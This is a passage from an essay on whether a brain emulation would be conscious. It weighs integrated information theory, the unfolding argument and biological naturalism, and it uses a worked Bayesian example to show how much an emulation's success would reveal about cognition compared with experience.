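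Kanai and Ma question how IIT's supporters divide a computer into units. The usual analysis starts from hardware elements, but they allow several pieces of hardware to count as one unit. They also question exclusion, which rules out a system having experiences at more than one level of detail. Without exclusion, a simulation might have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the structure of its transistors. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that exclusion is wrong, but anyone who rejects it can accept that the hardware has a different structure from the brain and still think the emulation has the brain's experiences.

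### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues challenged IIT in 2019 by arguing that experiments could never support it. Their argument uses the kind of unfolded circuit described earlier, which replaces a loop with a fresh set of components for each time step. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains, a system without feedback, and therefore with a phi of 0, can perfectly reproduce the inputs and outputs of any conscious system with feedback. The argument is:

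1. Researchers find out what people experience from what they say and do.
2. A brain and its unfolded twin would say and do the same things in every experiment.
3. IIT implies that the brain is conscious and the twin is not.
4. Therefore no experiment of this kind could show that IIT is right about the twin.

Nobody is likely to build such a twin, because unfolding one second of a human brain in one-millisecond steps would take 1,000 copies of its 10¹¹ neurons. But an emulation on an ordinary computer would raise the same problem, because IIT implies that it would lack the brain's experiences even if it behaved identically.

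One reply is to accept that experience and behaviour can each occur without the other. *What we are is more than what we do* describes consciousness as "being" rather than "doing", so functional criteria can't settle whether a system is conscious. This position is consistent, but it leaves researchers without their usual evidence in the disputed cases.

Another reply is that we can come to trust a theory by testing it in humans before applying it to machines. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the dispute depends on which theory better explains human consciousness. Scientists often reason this way, as when physicists accept claims about the centre of the sun, where nobody can go, because the theories behind them work elsewhere. This approach is difficult for IIT because a change in the brain that alters what people report also alters how the brain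 functions. If phi fell under anaesthesia, the brain's ability to process information would fall too, and a functional theory could predict the same loss of consciousness.

Kanai and Ma answer, as they did for their small machine and its unfolded circuit, that the brain and its twin differ inside. That's true, but the difference doesn't show which one is conscious. Kanai and Ma's own theory might also count only the brain as conscious, and reports couldn't confirm that either. The unfolding argument is therefore a problem for every theory that bases consciousness on more than inputs and outputs, including the view that an emulation is conscious because it has the brain's internal dynamics.

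### Why being alive might matter

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that only living systems can be conscious, though he doesn't think all of them are. He also allows that something could be alive without being made of carbon.

Seth begins his case with predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects wrong predictions. He thinks we experience the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body rather than to learn about it. For example, our blood pressure rises briefly as we stand up, which keeps us from fainting. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, since they concern how well the body is doing.

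This regulation continues down to single cells. A living cell is autopoietic, meaning it continually rebuilds its own materials and the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Neither a car factory nor a computer makes itself. Seth concludes that what a living system does can't be separated from what it is.

He connects the cell to the mind through the free energy principle. To survive, an organism must stay within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. Under certain mathematical assumptions, a system that does this can be treated as reducing its prediction errors. Metabolism and perception would then be the same kind of process at different scales.

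Some steps in this case have much better support than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Neurons continually maintain and rebuild themselves | Established biology |
| Some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds | Seth cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), but elsewhere says only that firing "may partly depend" on this |
| The brain perceives by reducing prediction errors | An influential theory, though prediction may only be a useful way to model perception |
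| Metabolism and perception reduce the same physical quantity | Disputed, as Seth acknowledges |
| Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, help to generate conscious states through their electromagnetic fields | A proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane |
| All experience rests on a basic feeling of being alive | Conjecture |
| Only living systems can be conscious | Conjecture, which Seth bases on the other claims |

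The better-supported claims suggest that our experiences feel the way they do because we are alive. Hunger, for example, presumably feels as it does because bodies need food. But that doesn't show that an emulation with the same organisation couldn't feel hungry. Seth says it is easier to defend the claim that we can understand human experience only by considering life than the stronger claim that experience depends on life. He also says his whole case may be wrong.

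Seth points out that every system we know to be conscious is alive. This is weak evidence, because those systems have a lot else in common, such as having nervous systems and having evolved on the same planet. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* replies that sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, so it would be suspicious if only beings made like us were conscious. This argument works well against anyone who thinks that experience requires carbon, but less well against Seth, because aliens that evolved would presumably be alive.

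An emulation could include metabolism, as the more detailed levels in the roadmap do. But simulated fuel doesn't power anything, and the computer would keep its memory intact even if the simulated cell were starving. Seth argues that simulating a process is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough to produce it. The disagreement about simulated storms therefore also applies to simulated metabolism.

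Seth also describes a more practical test, which bears on scale separation. Researchers would measure whether finer details add anything to what they can predict or control at the level of neural activity. The builders of an emulation could learn from such measurements which details they can leave out, but not whether the emulation would feel anything.

### Block on the machinery beneath a computation

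Block's 2025 paper *Can only meat machines be conscious?* argues for taking biology seriously without relying on Seth's account of prediction and life. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block distinguishes computational roles from the "subcomputational" mechanisms that fill them. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer could build one from transistors or water pipes, and the two gates would do the same computation through different mechanisms. Block thinks many theories of consciousness ignore the possibility that the particular biological mechanisms are necessary.

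Someone could object that those mechanisms are themselves doing smaller computations. Block admits that this can lead to an argument, but replies that anyone who keeps examining lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational. Even if he is right, this shows only that non-computational mechanisms exist. A defender of his proposal would still need to explain why experience depends on them.

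In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) reply with a version of the unfolding argument. They ask whether biology gives the brain an information-processing ability that no machine could have. If it doesn't, replacing part of someone's brain with a chip would not change what the person said, so no report could support a claim that their experience had changed.

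They compare this with a real case, in which researchers stimulated a blind patient's visual cortex through implanted electrodes and the patient reported seeing simple shapes or lights. We accept that the patient saw something because the patient said so. The case is of limited use, because the electrodes stimulated living neurons, which could have supplied whatever biological mechanism experience needs.

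If biology does give the brain a special ability, Klatzmann and Doerig think experiments could test whether it matters for consciousness. Researchers would have to show that no machine could have the ability and that consciousness changes when the ability changes. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of a neuron combining signals along its dendrites. Experiments have linked this to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do it.

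Kanai and Ma similarly ask defenders of biology to say what role the material plays. This is a reasonable demand, but functionalists, for their part, can't explain why the right organisation should feel like anything. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that the biological mechanism could matter even if no experiment could show it. Their argument therefore gives scientists a reason to study something else, but it isn't evidence that an emulation would be conscious.

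### Why an emulation would say that it was conscious

Suppose researchers finish an emulation and it passes the tests of behaviour, damage, learning and memory. It says that coffee smells wonderful and that its headache is getting worse. It would say these things because its builders copied the dynamics that produced such remarks in the original person. Someone who knew the copy was accurate could have predicted the words without having any opinion about whether the emulation felt anything.

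Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. When a stranger complains of a headache, we have evidence beyond the words, because the stranger has the same kind of brain as we do, made of the same materials. An emulation would share at most the brain's organisation. Its complaint can't show whether organisation is enough for experience, because we would expect the same complaint in either case.

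Three hypotheses cover most of the dispute:

- **Organisation is enough.** An accurate emulation has the original's experiences.
- **A silent feature is needed.** Experience requires something physical that the emulation lacks, but leaving it out makes no difference to behaviour.
- **A working feature is needed.** Experience requires something physical that the emulation lacks, and leaving it out makes the behaviour go wrong.

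A feature can affect real neurons and still be silent in this sense. If an electric field makes a neuron more likely to fire, a program can calculate the effect and adjust the simulated neuron without producing a field. IIT implies that the feature a computer lacks is silent, because its account of the computer applies even if the simulation is perfect. Biological naturalism could involve either kind of feature. Seth thinks that sufficiently accurate simulations might reproduce biological forms of intelligence, but he also considers the possibility that some of these forms could never be simulated.

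As an illustration, suppose someone starts out thinking that the three hypotheses are equally likely. They give a well-funded project a 90% chance of success if organisation is enough or if a silent feature is needed, leaving 10% for ordinary mistakes. If a working feature is needed, they give the project only a 10% chance. To update on a success, they multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of success under that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of all three, 0.633, so that the results add up to 1.

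| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of success | Product | Probability after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation is enough | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| A silent feature is needed | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| A working feature is needed | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.05 |

Success nearly eliminates the working-feature hypothesis. The other two hypotheses, if they started equal, remain tied because success was equally likely under both. Someone who instead began by thinking a silent feature was three times as likely as organisation being enough would still think so afterwards. With starting probabilities of 0.6 for the silent feature and 0.2 for each of the others, success would raise the silent feature to 0.73 and organisation to only 0.24. A sceptic could therefore reasonably become more confident that experience needs a silent feature after seeing the emulation work.

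A failed project would often tell us less than a successful one. Suppose the technology is still poor, so the chance of success is only 10% under the first two hypotheses and 1% if a working feature is needed. Success would then change the probabilities about as much as before. Failure would raise the probability that a working feature is needed only from 0.33 to about 0.35, because failure was likely under all three hypotheses. The technology is still poor today, so when a simulated fly falls over, the most likely explanation is that its builders left out or mismeasured something ordinary.

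### What could break the tie

Asking the emulation harder questions wouldn't show whether it feels anything, because an accurate copy would give the answers the original would have given. Emulating an infant's brain and raising the emulation without ever mentioning experience wouldn't settle the question either. If it later began to wonder why red looks the way it does, it wouldn't be repeating something the original had learned. But an accurate emulation would develop as the infant would have, whether or not it felt anything.

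Lesioning and stimulating the emulation could show whether it has the brain's organisation, and analysing its hardware could show whether it meets IIT's conditions. We could then work out what each theory implies about that machine, but we still wouldn't know which theory is true.

Research on humans is more promising. Klatzmann and Doerig describe the usual method of comparing conscious with unconscious processing, such as dreaming with dreamless sleep, or a target that someone sees with one that they miss. A theory gains support if it predicts when consciousness will change. As with anaesthesia, these comparisons are limited because function changes too. But theories can also differ in how much they explain. If a theory that required a particular physical feature predicted in detail why pain differs from warmth, and functional theories could only describe the difference, that would be a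 reason to favour the physical theory. Seth hopes that biology will explain and predict the character of experience in this way. No theory has yet done this well enough to settle the matter.

Philosophical arguments can also change the starting probabilities. Suppose the fading qualia argument convinced someone that organisation being enough was three times as likely as a silent feature, and they still gave a working feature a one in three chance. After a successful emulation, they would give organisation a probability of about 0.71 and the silent feature about 0.24. This three-to-one ratio would come entirely from the argument, because the emulation's success would not change it.

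The silent-feature hypothesis has a further problem if the feature has no effects even in a living brain. People would then say that they are conscious with or without it, so their reports give no reason to think that experience depends on it. This problem doesn't affect a feature that influences real neurons, such as an electric field. Such a feature could help to cause a living person's remark about a headache, even though a calculation replaces it in the emulation.

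An emulation could also show how remarks about experience arise. Researchers could pause it in the middle of a sentence about a headache, change one signal and see whether the rest of the sentence changed. They might eventually explain why people believe they have experiences that are hard to describe in physical terms. If the explanation needed only the brain's organisation, functionalists would probably take it as support for their view. Their opponents could reply that it explained what people say about experience without explaining experience itself. The explanation would still be useful because it would show which processes a theory of consciousness has to account for.

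### Whether success would show that minds can have different materials

Sandberg and Bostrom write that "sufficient apparent success" would be "persuasive evidence for multiple realizability", the assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental states. The illustrative numbers let us test this claim separately for cognition and for experience.

The claim is sound for cognition. If remembering and reasoning are abilities to do certain things in the right way, an emulation has them whether organisation is enough for experience or a silent feature is missing. A successful emulation raises the combined probability of those two hypotheses from 0.67 to 0.95. The result would be even more convincing if the emulation had learned new skills and solved problems that the original had never met. Someone who agreed with Searle that understanding needs the brain's own causal powers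 could still deny that the emulation reasons, but they would have to say what it failed to do.

The evidence is much weaker for experience. The probability that organisation is enough rises from 0.33 to 0.47, entirely because the working feature is nearly ruled out. This gives some support, since many people who doubt emulation expect it to fail, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who already expected an emulation to behave perfectly and feel nothing. The evidence matters most here because the roadmap needs multiple realizability only for mind emulation.

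Multiple realizability, the view that minds can exist in many materials, doesn't imply that an emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. Under integrated information theory (IIT), a silicon brain with the right physical connections could have experiences while a computer simulating the same brain did not. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* similarly says that conscious AI doesn't depend on computational functionalism. Someone could therefore accept multiple realizability and still want to know what kind of machine was running an emulation before deciding whether it felt pain.
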